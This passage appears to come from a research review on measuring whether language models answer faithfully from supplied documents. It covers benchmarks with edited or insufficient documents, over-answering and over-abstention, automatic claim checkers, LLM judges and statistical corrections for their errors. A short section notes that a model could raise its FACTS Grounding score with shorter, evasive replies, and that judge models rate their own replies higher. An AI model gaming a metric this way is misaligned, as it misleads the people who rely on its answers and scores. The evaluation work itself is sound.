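| MultiHop | 1,000 | Several Wikipedia passages that the reader must combine | Replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one |
| SingleHop | 762 | One passage from *SQuAD* | Had a model remove or blur the key information |
| ConOri | 791 | A true document from ConFiQA | Same as SingleHop |
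| ConCF | 791 | The altered version of that document | Same as SingleHop |

The edits can be very small. One *SQuAD* passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The insufficient version deletes "in Massachusetts in 1852" and is otherwise identical. A model that has memorized the date can easily supply it.

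Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrote the documents. Two postgraduate students then checked the results and kept only the documents that lacked the evidence. They kept 762 of 1,000 rewritten *SQuAD* passages and 791 of 1,000 from ConFiQA. Zhang and colleagues present these rates as a success for the method, but more than a fifth of the rewrites failed. Without the human check, the test would have penalised models for correctly reading evidence that was still there.

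The prompt tells the model to answer only from the document, with its reasoning, and to reply "I don't know" if the document is insufficient. Another model then labels each reply as correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). Besides the rates of over-answering, over-abstention and leakage, Zhang and colleagues report two scores for the pair of replies. If y⁺ is the reply to the sufficient document and y⁻ the reply to the insufficient one, and P means the share of questions, these are:

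DFAcc = P(y⁺ is C or W, and y⁻ is IDK)

SFAcc = P(y⁺ is C, and y⁻ is IDK)

DFAcc (decision faithfulness accuracy) gives credit when the model answers with the evidence and abstains without it, even if the answer is wrong. SFAcc (strict faithfulness accuracy) also requires the answer to be right. Suppose a model wrongly replies "Duke" to the true basketball report and "I don't know" to the one without a result. That pair counts towards DFAcc but not SFAcc. If it replies "Arkansas" both times, the pair counts towards neither, because the model didn't abstain when the result was missing.

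### What 39 models did

Zhang and colleagues report 39 sets of results for 27 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve Qwen models were tested twice, once in a "thinking" mode that produces long reasoning before the answer and once without it. The newest models date from April 2026. All 27 are open, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models behave.

Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 lean towards over-answering, but the averages in their table show 34. The table below gives five examples, averaged over the four subsets.

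| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct with evidence | DFAcc | SFAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 78.4% | 74.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 76.5% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, not thinking | 27.9% | 6.4% | 78.5% | 66.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 81.4% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 37.9% | 41.7% | 32.4% |

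Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode had the best strict score. The models in the bottom two rows have nearly equal paired scores but opposite faults. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode answered more than half the questions whose evidence was missing, while Olmo-3-7B abstained on almost half the questions it could have answered. The paired scores alone would not help a law firm choose between them. The firm would worry more about unsupported answers, since a lawyer notices a missing answer but may not notice an unsupported one.

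Thinking increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 Qwen models that have both modes. The best model in the table is one of the two exceptions. The increase may occur because much recent training rewards correct answers and treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation for over-answering in general.

### Why separate scores look better than paired ones

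Earlier tests usually reported accuracy on answerable questions and the rate of correct abstention separately. Both figures are at least as high as SFAcc, which counts a pair only if both replies are right. Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 questions correctly with the evidence and abstains on 7 of the same 10 without it. It gets 7 pairs right if its failures overlap as much as possible, but only 5 if they all fall on different questions. Someone who saw only the 80% and the 70% could easily overestimate the model's reliability.

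Gemma-4-31B answered correctly on 76.5% of sufficient documents and abstained on 77.0% of insufficient ones, but did both for only 57.6% of questions. That is close to the 58.9% (76.5% × 77.0%) expected if the two outcomes were independent. The other four models in the table are also within two points of the product of their own two rates. So answering a question correctly with the evidence hardly predicts whether a model will abstain on the same question without it.

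This weakens the case for paired scoring, since a tester could have estimated SFAcc for these models by multiplying two ordinary scores. Pairing is still useful, because if answerable and unanswerable questions come from different collections, a model can learn to abstain on a type of question without checking the document, as happened when Zhang and colleagues trained models on mismatched data. Giving every question both a document that answers it and one that doesn't removes that cue.

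### How much of the over-answering comes from memory

All the models leaked to some extent, and in most families the larger ones leaked more. This fits the idea that larger models store more knowledge and so can fill more gaps. But leakage explains only part of the over-answering, since most over-answers in every family were wrong. The Llama models over-answered on 36.4% of insufficient documents on average, and their answer was correct on 14.7%. For the Qwen3.5 models in thinking mode, the figures were 46.6% and 6.9%.

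Some of those wrong answers still came from memory, but the definition of leakage misses them in the ConCF subset, where the "correct" answer is the false one from the altered document. Once that evidence is gone, a model that falls back on memory will tend to give the true answer, which counts as wrong. Measured leakage in this subset is therefore likely to be close to zero whatever the model does. If so, average leakage over the other three subsets is about a third higher than the published figure.

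ConOri and ConCF contain the same questions, so they also allow a direct comparison of true and altered documents. Gemma-4-31B gave the document's answer 85.5% of the time when it was true and 42.1% when it was false. For Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode, the rate fell from 89.6% to 54.2%. These drops are large, given that both models were explicitly told to use only the document. The results don't show how many errors came from memory, because the scoring counts both remembered answers and misreadings as "wrong".

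### What can go wrong with an edited document

Swapped names can leave a passage that no longer makes sense. If "Duke" replaces "Arkansas" in a match report, the coach is still Nolan Richardson and the fans may still be celebrating in Fayetteville. A careful reader would suspect a mistake, and a model that abstains may be reacting to the contradiction rather than to its own memory. In PFaithBench, Qwen3-8B without thinking abstained on 13.9% of ConFiQA's true documents and 45.8% of the altered ones. For Phi-4, the rates were 8.5% and 24.3%. These scores don't show whether the models recognised the claims as false or found the text incoherent.

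Ming and colleagues point out that documents a language model writes from scratch are more coherent. But a fluent essay on how magnetism keeps wood afloat is still obviously absurd, and a model might take the task for a game or fiction.

Aliases can cause errors both in editing the document and in scoring the answers. The editor has to find every form of the old answer, because a single remaining "Razorbacks" would leave evidence for Arkansas. The scoring program has to recognise every form of both the old and new answers. If it doesn't match "the Hogs" to Arkansas, it counts a remembered answer as "neither" and understates how often the model answers from memory. A language model judge handles these variants better but makes other mistakes.

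An altered document also tests reliance poorly if the model never knew the fact, and the popularity of ConFiQA's subjects only roughly indicates what a given model remembers. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) first asked every question without a document to check what each model knew. The questions are about news events, such as whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. On 1,825 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 answered 78% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 only 41%.

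The score depends heavily on whether the model could already answer the question without the passage. When the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 repeated the false answer from an altered passage 79.9% of the time. The rate was 91.6% on the questions it had failed without a passage, which implies about 63% on those it had answered correctly. Only the 63% measures how often the model follows the document when it conflicts with memory. The division is rough because Lai and Huang asked each question only once without a passage, and a model may know a fact but fail to produce it on one attempt.

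### The effect of the prompt

Lai and Huang also compared two prompts on the same questions and altered passages. The Baseline prompt lets the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and asks for the answer it believes to be correct. The Verify prompt tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from it or abstain.

One might expect the check to protect the model from false passages. On the older events it did the reverse in all five models. GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer 42.7% of the time with Baseline and 74.8% with Verify. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the rate went from 33.9% to 87.0%. Because both prompts used the same items, Lai and Huang could count the individual changes. On 976 questions o4-mini gave the false answer only with Verify, and on 6 it gave it only with Baseline:

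change = 100 × (976 − 6) ÷ 1,825 = 53.2 percentage points

The Verify instruction, which led GPT-5.1 to accept more false passages, also made models worse at using true ones. GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained more.

To find out why, Lai and Huang tried other prompts on 902 questions about recent events. Telling the models to give the passage priority, with no mention of checking, made all five repeat more false answers. For o4-mini, the rate was 82.3% with Baseline, 97.3% with passage priority and 95.6% with Verify. The priority instruction seems to cause most of the increase, and the check reduces it only slightly. The prompts also differ in other wording, so this comparison can't fully isolate the effect of either instruction.

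Lai and Huang count a false answer as an error even when the prompt gives the passage priority, but someone testing strict faithfulness would consider the same 97.3% excellent.

Instructions meant for bad documents can also lower accuracy on good ones. When Ming and colleagues added their instruction about conflicting documents to questions with ordinary, consistent passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. In everyday use nobody knows beforehand which documents are bad, so every prompt would have to include the instruction.

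### Renewing the questions

A fixed set of edited documents becomes less reliable as a test over time. Models may train on the collections the documents came from, and Ming and colleagues suspect that this had already happened with some of FaithEval's sources. Facts also change. A worked example in *Context-DPO* lists Joe Biden as the American head of state, which stopped being true in January 2025. After such a change, a newer model may reply from memory with the current name, and a program that still looks for the old one will count the reply as neither faithful to the document nor recalled from memory.

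Lai and Huang designed FutureBench, published in November 2026, so that others can keep adding to it. It takes dated questions about world events from TiEBe, a collection with a procedure for adding new events. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash writes three news-style passages of similar length. One supports the true answer, one supports a false answer, and one leaves the question open. A program checks that the right names appear in each, and Gemini is run again if they don't.

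The current version has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the tested models' training cutoffs. For each new generation of models, Lai and Huang recommend repeating the old questions with exactly the same passages, to see what has changed in the models, and also running a new set about more recent events. The two results should stay separate, because new questions may be easier or harder than old ones.

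Renewal makes it harder to study conflicts with memory. Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about recent events correctly, so they knew little that could contradict the passages and mostly accepted them. With the Baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 repeated 92.0% of the false answers about recent events, compared with 42.7% of those about older events. The newest questions are therefore the safest from earlier exposure but the least useful for testing whether a document can overrule memory, until later models have learned about the events.

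By then the passages may also be in the models' training data, since Lai and Huang have put the benchmark's data online. The models they tested are no longer current, and they did not record the exact versions, so later comparisons will be less certain. They also used Gemini both to write the passages and to judge the replies. GPT-5.1's judgments matched Gemini's on 92.0% of a sample of 200, but no person checked them. Automating both steps makes it easier to add questions, but a mistaken passage can then affect the scores without anyone having read it.

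## Scoring longer answers claim by claim

A program can compare the reply "Duke" with a list of accepted answers, but that doesn't work for a two-page summary of a contract. A good summary can take countless forms, and a bad one is usually right in some places and wrong in others. Researchers therefore split a longer answer into claims, check each claim against the document, and report the share that the document supports:

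support score = supported claims ÷ all claims

### A short answer worked by hand

Suppose the document reads, in full, "Arkansas beat Duke 76 to 72 in Charlotte to win the 1994 NCAA championship." A model asked to describe the final writes: "Arkansas won the 1994 championship by four points. Nolan Richardson's team beat Duke in Charlotte to take the university's second title." A tester might find six claims in this reply.

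| Claim | Does the document support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas won the 1994 championship | yes | yes |
| The margin was four points | yes, by subtraction | yes |
| Arkansas beat Duke | yes | yes |
| The game took place in Charlotte | yes | yes |
| Nolan Richardson coached Arkansas | no | yes |
| It was Arkansas's second title | no | no |

The document supports four of the six claims, so the support score is 67%. A factuality test would score the same reply 83%, because it would also count the claim that Richardson coached the team. That claim is true, but the document doesn't mention a coach, so it presumably came from the model's training data. The claim about a second title is wrong, since Arkansas had never won before.

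The score depends on how the tester divides the answer. Counting whole sentences gives 50%, because only the first sentence has full support. A rule that fails any reply with an unsupported claim gives zero. Treating "Arkansas won a championship" and "this happened in 1994" as separate claims gives 5 ÷ 7 = 71%. Perez divides answers using written rules, such as separating a figure from any interpretation of it and splitting a list into its items. Using the same rules before and after an intervention probably matters more than the exact rules chosen.

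*MiniCheck*, a paper on automatic checking, mentions biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. Few research groups can pay people to check thousands of answers this way, so most use a program.

### Automatic checkers

To compare such programs, *MiniCheck* (2024) combined ten collections of claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. The result is a test set called LLM-AggreFact, and its maintainers later added an eleventh collection. The claims come mostly from model-written summaries and answers. The test uses balanced accuracy:

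balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, however rare unsupported claims are.

The oldest approach in common use is the entailment classifier, which is trained on pairs of short texts labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These classifiers do poorly when a claim contains several facts or when the evidence is spread over several sentences. In one discussion from the test set, Lin says airlines will blame the weather and labour problems. Trippler replies "Weather, I understand", but thinks airlines can control their labour problems. A summary then states that experts reject both excuses. To catch the error, a checker has to treat weather and labour as separate claims and combine what the two speakers said. Two classifiers trained on entailment data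 scored only 61.0% and 61.4% on LLM-AggreFact. The one that scored 61.0% had 11 billion parameters, so the low scores were probably not due to small model size.

The MiniCheck paper introduced small models of the same name, whose training data addresses this weakness. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only in combination, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. The best model, with 770 million parameters, was trained on about 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 older entailment examples. It scored 74.7% and checked the whole test set for $0.24, while GPT-4 scored 75.3% and cost $107.

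These specialised models also have weaknesses. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a later version of MiniCheck, with seven billion parameters, did much worse than the best large model on claims that need several steps of reasoning. Smaller versions can read only a few hundred words at a time, so they check a long document in pieces. If a claim draws on two distant pieces, neither supports it alone.

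General-purpose models can also act as judges if they are given the document and a claim and asked whether the document supports the claim. They reason better than small models but cost more. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that checking an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost ten times as much as writing it.

The prompt strongly affects how many unfaithful replies a model judge misses. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried seven prompts on replies that people had already judged. GPT-4o missed 94% of the unfaithful replies when prompted for one verdict on the whole reply. It missed 32% when prompted to label every sentence and quote the evidence, but it also wrongly flagged 17% of the faithful replies instead of 1%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also missed far fewer unfaithful replies when prompted to check replies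 in parts.

Splitting sentences further, into single facts, seems to improve accuracy only slightly. In *MiniCheck*, it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and doubled the cost. It does still show which part of a sentence is wrong.

Worked examples help more reliably. Seo and colleagues added nine to the prompt and improved 11 of the 12 large models they tested. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a similar method from Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they add unsupported claims. Vectara gives the judge examples of errors that people have marked.

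### How far checkers agree with people

The best published scores on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026 were about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a system that combines the verdicts of three models, and 79.45% for the best single model, nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells the system, but they have released its verdicts on all 29,320 claims so that others can recompute the score. The table shows how the system and its three models did on a sample of 2,992 claims.

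| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model, and the whole system's lead over it is not statistically significant. Readers A and C differ by one point in balanced accuracy, but Reader A misses about a third of the unsupported claims, while Reader C misses about a fifth. Someone using Reader A would therefore report fewer errors for the same answers.

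Progress looks slow, considering that GPT-4 scored 75.3% on the original ten collections in 2024. Unreliable human labels may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues reviewed 1,749 claims, most of them from LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% of the labels wrong and another 9.1% of the claims too ambiguous to label. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, on a related measure, from 76.0 to 86.0. MiniCheck's score also rose, but its rank fell from second to fifth. The review may exaggerate the gain, because the researchers looked for bad labels only where large models disagreed with them. Still, some judgments counted as errors for today's checkers are probably correct.

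The problem is worst in some collections, including AggreFact-CNN, which consists of news summaries. In a sample from it, Seo and colleagues started with 47 claims labelled unsupported and ended with 21. GauntletScore has its largest lead on this collection, scoring 76.5% against 70.1% for the next best system. The test contains only 57 claims labelled unsupported, so a few doubtful labels could change that lead considerably.

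Checkers with similar scores also disagree about which claims are wrong. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which had about the same balanced accuracy. In 5 of 14 collections, the two checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them called unsupported. A developer who reads the flagged claims to find out what a model does wrong could therefore reach different conclusions with different checkers.

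### FACTS Grounding and evasive replies

Google DeepMind (2024) released FACTS Grounding to test long answers to realistic requests. It has 1,719 examples, about half of them private so that developers cannot train on them. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a human-written request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. In one example, the user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners.

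A reply passes only if every claim that needs support has it. This rule penalises longer replies. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a reply with 10 claims passes 82% of the time, and one with 30 claims passes only 55% of the time. A model could therefore improve its score by writing less.

In the extreme case, a reply can get a perfect support score while containing almost no information. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model might answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports everything in that answer, but the answer gives none of the reasons the user wanted.

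FACTS Grounding therefore disqualifies a reply that doesn't properly address the request, and counts it as a failure even if the document fully supports it. In the first version, a reply was disqualified only if all three judge models found it inadequate. Disqualification lowered the scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The rule probably catches only the worst cases, because on a separate set of 450 replies, each judge seems to have missed more than 60% of those that people considered inadequate.

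The test also uses several models to judge support and averages their results, partly because models tend to favour their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own replies 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the test, which keeps the requests and documents but replaces the three judges with two newer ones. The table compares each judge's verdicts with those of people. The last two rows are calculated from the published precision and recall on 320 replies.

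| Judge | Version | Unfaithful replies caught | Faithful replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | first | 44% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | first | 55% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | first | 68% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | second | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | second | 68% | 27% |

All three old judges did worse than the new ones on the newer version's set of replies. The new judges look no better when each version's own results are compared, but those results come from different sets of replies. The old judges also did worse on the newer set than on the original one, partly because Jacovi and colleagues had used the original set to choose the best of seven prompts for each judge. A judge's error rates on one set of replies may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates on another.

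In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest support score, 74.2%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Pro did better on closed-book questions in the same suite, scoring 76.4% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.2%, but its greater factual knowledge did not make its answers more faithful to the documents.

### Labelling where each claim came from

A support score doesn't distinguish a misread figure from an invented fact, although the two need different fixes. In September 2026, Perez published a geographic benchmark in which models answer from a short brief about a neighbourhood. It separates the two errors using labels for source and correctness, which combine into four categories.

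| Label | Where the claim came from | Correct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief-true | the brief | yes | "8,440 residents" |
| Brief-false | the brief | no | "over 90 restaurants", when the brief lists 79 |
| Recall | outside the brief | yes | the neighbourhood is the Marais in Paris |
| Hallucination | outside the brief | no | three nearby metro stations, which the brief never mentions |

Perez tested 16 configurations of open models on places in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, ten times each. The first two questions asked about the brief, and the third contained a false premise. In Chicago, for example, the user praised the easy access to supermarkets, although the brief listed none. Perez scored each configuration's resistance to the false premise out of 30 across the three cities. The two versions of Gemma-4 scored 22.5 and 23, Qwen3 models between 10 and 20.5, Llama models between 2 and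 6.5, and Gemma-3 models between 1 and 4.

Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated in its first two answers that the brief listed no supermarket, but then accepted supermarkets the user mentioned in eight of ten runs. A test with only the first two questions would have missed this.

The labels don't cleanly separate reliance from reading skill. In Chicago, accepting the false premise meant inventing supermarkets, so the share of hallucinated claims was 9% to 16% among the model families that accepted it and at most 2.1% among those that rejected it. In Hanoi, the user suggested that hardly anyone lived in the Old Quarter. Nearly every model agreed, but hallucinations stayed close to zero because the models argued from the brief, for instance by calling the Old Quarter's 7,131 residents a low number. These claims counted as misreadings, although the same models had often read the figures correctly one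 question earlier.

A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, assigned most of the labels. It agreed with a person on 85.0% of the 2,203 claims that both labelled. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.685. When Perez merged the labels into acceptable and wrong, agreement rose to 91.6%, so the source of a claim was harder to judge than its correctness. Of the 330 disagreements, 88 were about general remarks, such as the claim that convenience stores sell little fresh produce. The person thought these remarks followed from the brief, while the model attributed them to outside knowledge.

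### What citations add

Asking the model for its sources is another way to find out where an answer came from. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides long documents into numbered chunks and requires the model to cite the chunks that support each statement. An entailment classifier then checks the citations. Citation recall measures whether the cited chunks fully support the statements, citation precision measures how many of the citations are relevant, and F1 combines the two. The test has 2,080 examples from 11 tasks.

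Models with similar answers can differ greatly in their citations. One task hides a piece of information in a long text and asks for it, with these results:

| Model | Answer score | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-57B | 94.2 | 15.8 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that open models rely more on what they learned in training. This doesn't explain Qwen2-57B's result very well, because the model is unlikely to have learned in training what the testers had just hidden in a text. It more likely found the right chunk but gave the wrong number, or none. A citation score measures a useful ability, since a reader with the right chunk number can check a claim in seconds, but a low score is weak evidence that the answer came from memory. Wallat and colleagues showed with their planted words that a high score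 has limits too.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are unfaithful. A judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. It will report:

0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 4% + 4.75% = 8.75%

The reported rate is nearly twice the true one, and more than half of the flagged answers are faithful. The error also makes improvements look smaller. If an intervention halves the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate falls by only about a fifth, to 6.9%.

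Real rates are often in this range. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard for October 2026, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Those rates also came from an automatic checker.

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can work backwards. Let u be the true share of unfaithful answers, s the share of unfaithful answers that the judge catches, f the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flags, and r the rate it reports. Then:

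r = s × u + f × (1 − u)

Solving for u gives:

u = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 3.75 ÷ 75 = 5%, the true rate. Epidemiologists have long used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. A tester estimates s and f by having people label a sample of the answers.

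The correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, because it divides by their difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this difference, called Youden's J, beside any corrected result. In the example, J is 0.75, so a one-point error in r shifts the corrected rate by 1.3 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash as a FACTS judge, J is about 0.32, and the same error shifts the corrected rate by about 3 points.

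The FACTS judges also show how much such errors can change leaderboard scores. In the test with human labels, the two newer judges accepted an average of 78% of the faithful replies and 42% of the unfaithful ones. If those rates held for every model, one that was always faithful would score 78%, and one that was never faithful would still score 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to the maximum, and Cheng and colleagues may be overestimating how much room the test leaves for improvement. But OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%, which is below that minimum. Disqualified replies could explain part of the gap, though in the first version they lowered no model's score by more than 5%. More likely, the judges' error rates differed for o4-mini's replies.

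### When an intervention changes the style

The same problem arises when a tester compares one model before and after an intervention. The correction works for both versions only if s and f stay the same, and they may not if the intervention changes how the model writes. Godbole and Jia found that checkers rely heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the document. An example of such a claim is "Duke beat Arkansas 76 to 72 in Charlotte", which swaps two names. The checkers also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when those claims used different words from the document.

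Suppose, then, that an intervention makes the model copy more phrases from the document but leaves 5% of its answers unfaithful. The judge now catches 60% of the unfaithful answers instead of 80%, and wrongly flags 2% of the faithful ones instead of 5%. It reports:

0.60 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 3% + 1.9% = 4.9%

The reported rate has fallen from 8.75% to 4.9%, although the model is no more faithful than before. Correcting the new rate with the old error rates gives an even more misleading result, because (4.9% − 5%) ÷ 75% is slightly below zero. The tester would conclude that the intervention had removed every unfaithful answer.

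Fiedler found a similar failure when comparing two models' answers to biology exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models can make the worse one look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true difference. In simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

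The safest remedy is to have people label answers from both before and after the intervention, and to estimate the judge's errors separately for each. A method called PPI++ does this by starting from the human labels:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people label 6% of a sample unfaithful, while the judge labels 9% of that sample and 8% of all the answers unfaithful. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 6% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%) = 5.5%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor.

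Either method needs a fair number of labels. If 5% of answers are unfaithful, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten unfaithful ones. A judge that catches eight of those ten could have a true catch rate from about 45% to 97%.

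## MCTest as a reading control

A multiple-choice test avoids relying on an unreliable judge because the tester knows the right option in advance and a program only has to compare letters. *MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) introduced 660 fictional children's stories, each with four questions and four options per question, to measure progress in machine reading. Simple programs of the time answered fewer than 60% of the questions in the larger part of the collection correctly. A tester can also use the stories to check whether an intervention has harmed a model's reading. The test has some advantages and several weaknesses for this different purpose.

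### Writing and checking the stories

Richardson and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, $2.50 to write a story of 150 to 300 words for a young child, along with four questions and their answer options. As the workers typed, a program checked each word against a list of about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. Workers could not submit the story until they had replaced every word not on the list, except names. At least two of the questions had to require more than one sentence of the story to answer, so that finding a single matching sentence would not be enough. The workers labeled these questions themselves.

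Richardson and colleagues collected the 160 stories of the first part, MC160, and corrected them by hand. About two thirds needed at least one correction. For the 500 stories of the second part, MC500, they relied more on screening. Workers first had to pass a grammar test, which in a trial raised the average quality of stories from 3.2 to 4.3 out of 5 and cut the share about animals from 73% to 30%. A new rule also required at least two wrong answers to appear in the story if the right one did, so that a program couldn't simply pick the only option it found in the text.

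Ten other workers then took each test. Richardson and colleagues discarded raters with less than 80% accuracy, including one who answered 1,056 questions and got 29% right, little better than guessing. In MC500 they reviewed 29 questions that at least five raters had got wrong or called unclear, and fixed 21.

| Part | Training stories | Development stories | Test stories | Test questions | Raters' accuracy |
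|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 240 | 97.7% |
| MC500 | 300 | 50 | 150 | 600 | 96.9% |

The training and development stories are for building and adjusting a system, and the test stories are for measuring it. MC500 makes the better control because its test set is larger, with 600 questions.

In one MC500 story, a turtle called James keeps getting into trouble. He eats two jars of pudding in a grocery store, then orders 15 bags of fries at a restaurant and leaves without paying. His aunt is waiting in his room to tell him off, and about a month later he resolves to behave. One question asks what James did after he ordered the fries.

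| Option | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| A. went to the grocery store | He did this before he ordered the fries |
| B. went home without paying | Correct |
| C. ate them | The story doesn't mention it |
| D. made up his mind to be a better turtle | He did this about a month later |

Someone who had not read the story would probably choose C. A reader who remembers the events but mixes up their order could choose A or D.

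### Why invented stories suit a control

A model can learn what James did only by reading the story, so its memory offers little help. This is an advantage over the basketball reports, where memory can supply the right answer for the true version and interfere with the altered one. An intervention that only makes a model prefer documents to memory should therefore leave its MCTest score about the same.

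A model's reading ability can differ greatly from its faithfulness to a document. *MRCEval* (2025), a collection of reading tasks, found that models were good at extracting simple facts about people and things but bad at following passages that contradict what they learned in training. Mistral Large scored 82.5% on extracting the facts and 22.5% on following the passages.

MCTest is also small enough for a tester to repeat after every change to a model. The 600 test questions, each with its story and options, come to about 140,000 words of input.

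MCTest is one possible control, but using it is not standard practice. Goyal and Daumé chose tests of general knowledge and school mathematics as general controls. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) uses *SQuAD*, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (a set of questions that need several Wikipedia passages) alongside two collections of altered documents. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), which proposes a form of contrastive decoding, scores the same questions once with altered passages and once with the originals.

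Keeping the questions the same allows a close comparison, and testing on the original passages shows directly whether the intervention harms ordinary use. But because those passages are about real things, a model that reads worse after an intervention could still answer many of the questions correctly from memory, which would hide some of the damage.

### Two ways to score an answer

A tester can score MCTest by probability or by generation. In probability scoring, the prompt contains the story, the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". A program reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) scores two multiple-choice tests this way.

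Another form of probability scoring compares the wording of the options instead of their letters. A longer option is usually less probable just because it has more tokens, so the tester divides by length:

option score = log-probability of the option's words ÷ number of tokens

Suppose the wrong answer "ate them" has a log-probability of −5 over two tokens, and the correct answer "went home without paying" has −8 over four. The wrong answer has the higher total, but dividing by the number of tokens gives it −2.5 and the correct answer −2, so the correct answer is chosen.

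In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and a program looks for the option letter in it. *Two Views, Two Strengths* scores the multiple-choice part of FaithEval this way. The program takes the first option letter that stands alone in the reply and counts a reply without one as wrong. This rule can reject a correct answer. Another question about James asks where he went after the grocery store, and the right answer is C, a fast food restaurant. If a model replies "A fast food restaurant", the program could mistake the article "A" for option A, "his deck".

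The two methods can disagree after an intervention even if they agreed before it. Suppose training teaches a model to reply in full sentences and mention its source. When asked about the fries, it now writes, "According to the story, he went home without paying." Generation scoring marks this as wrong because it contains no letter. Probability scoring may show no change. If the probability of B falls from 90% to 0.9% and that of each other letter falls from 2% to 0.02%, B is still the most probable of the four letters.

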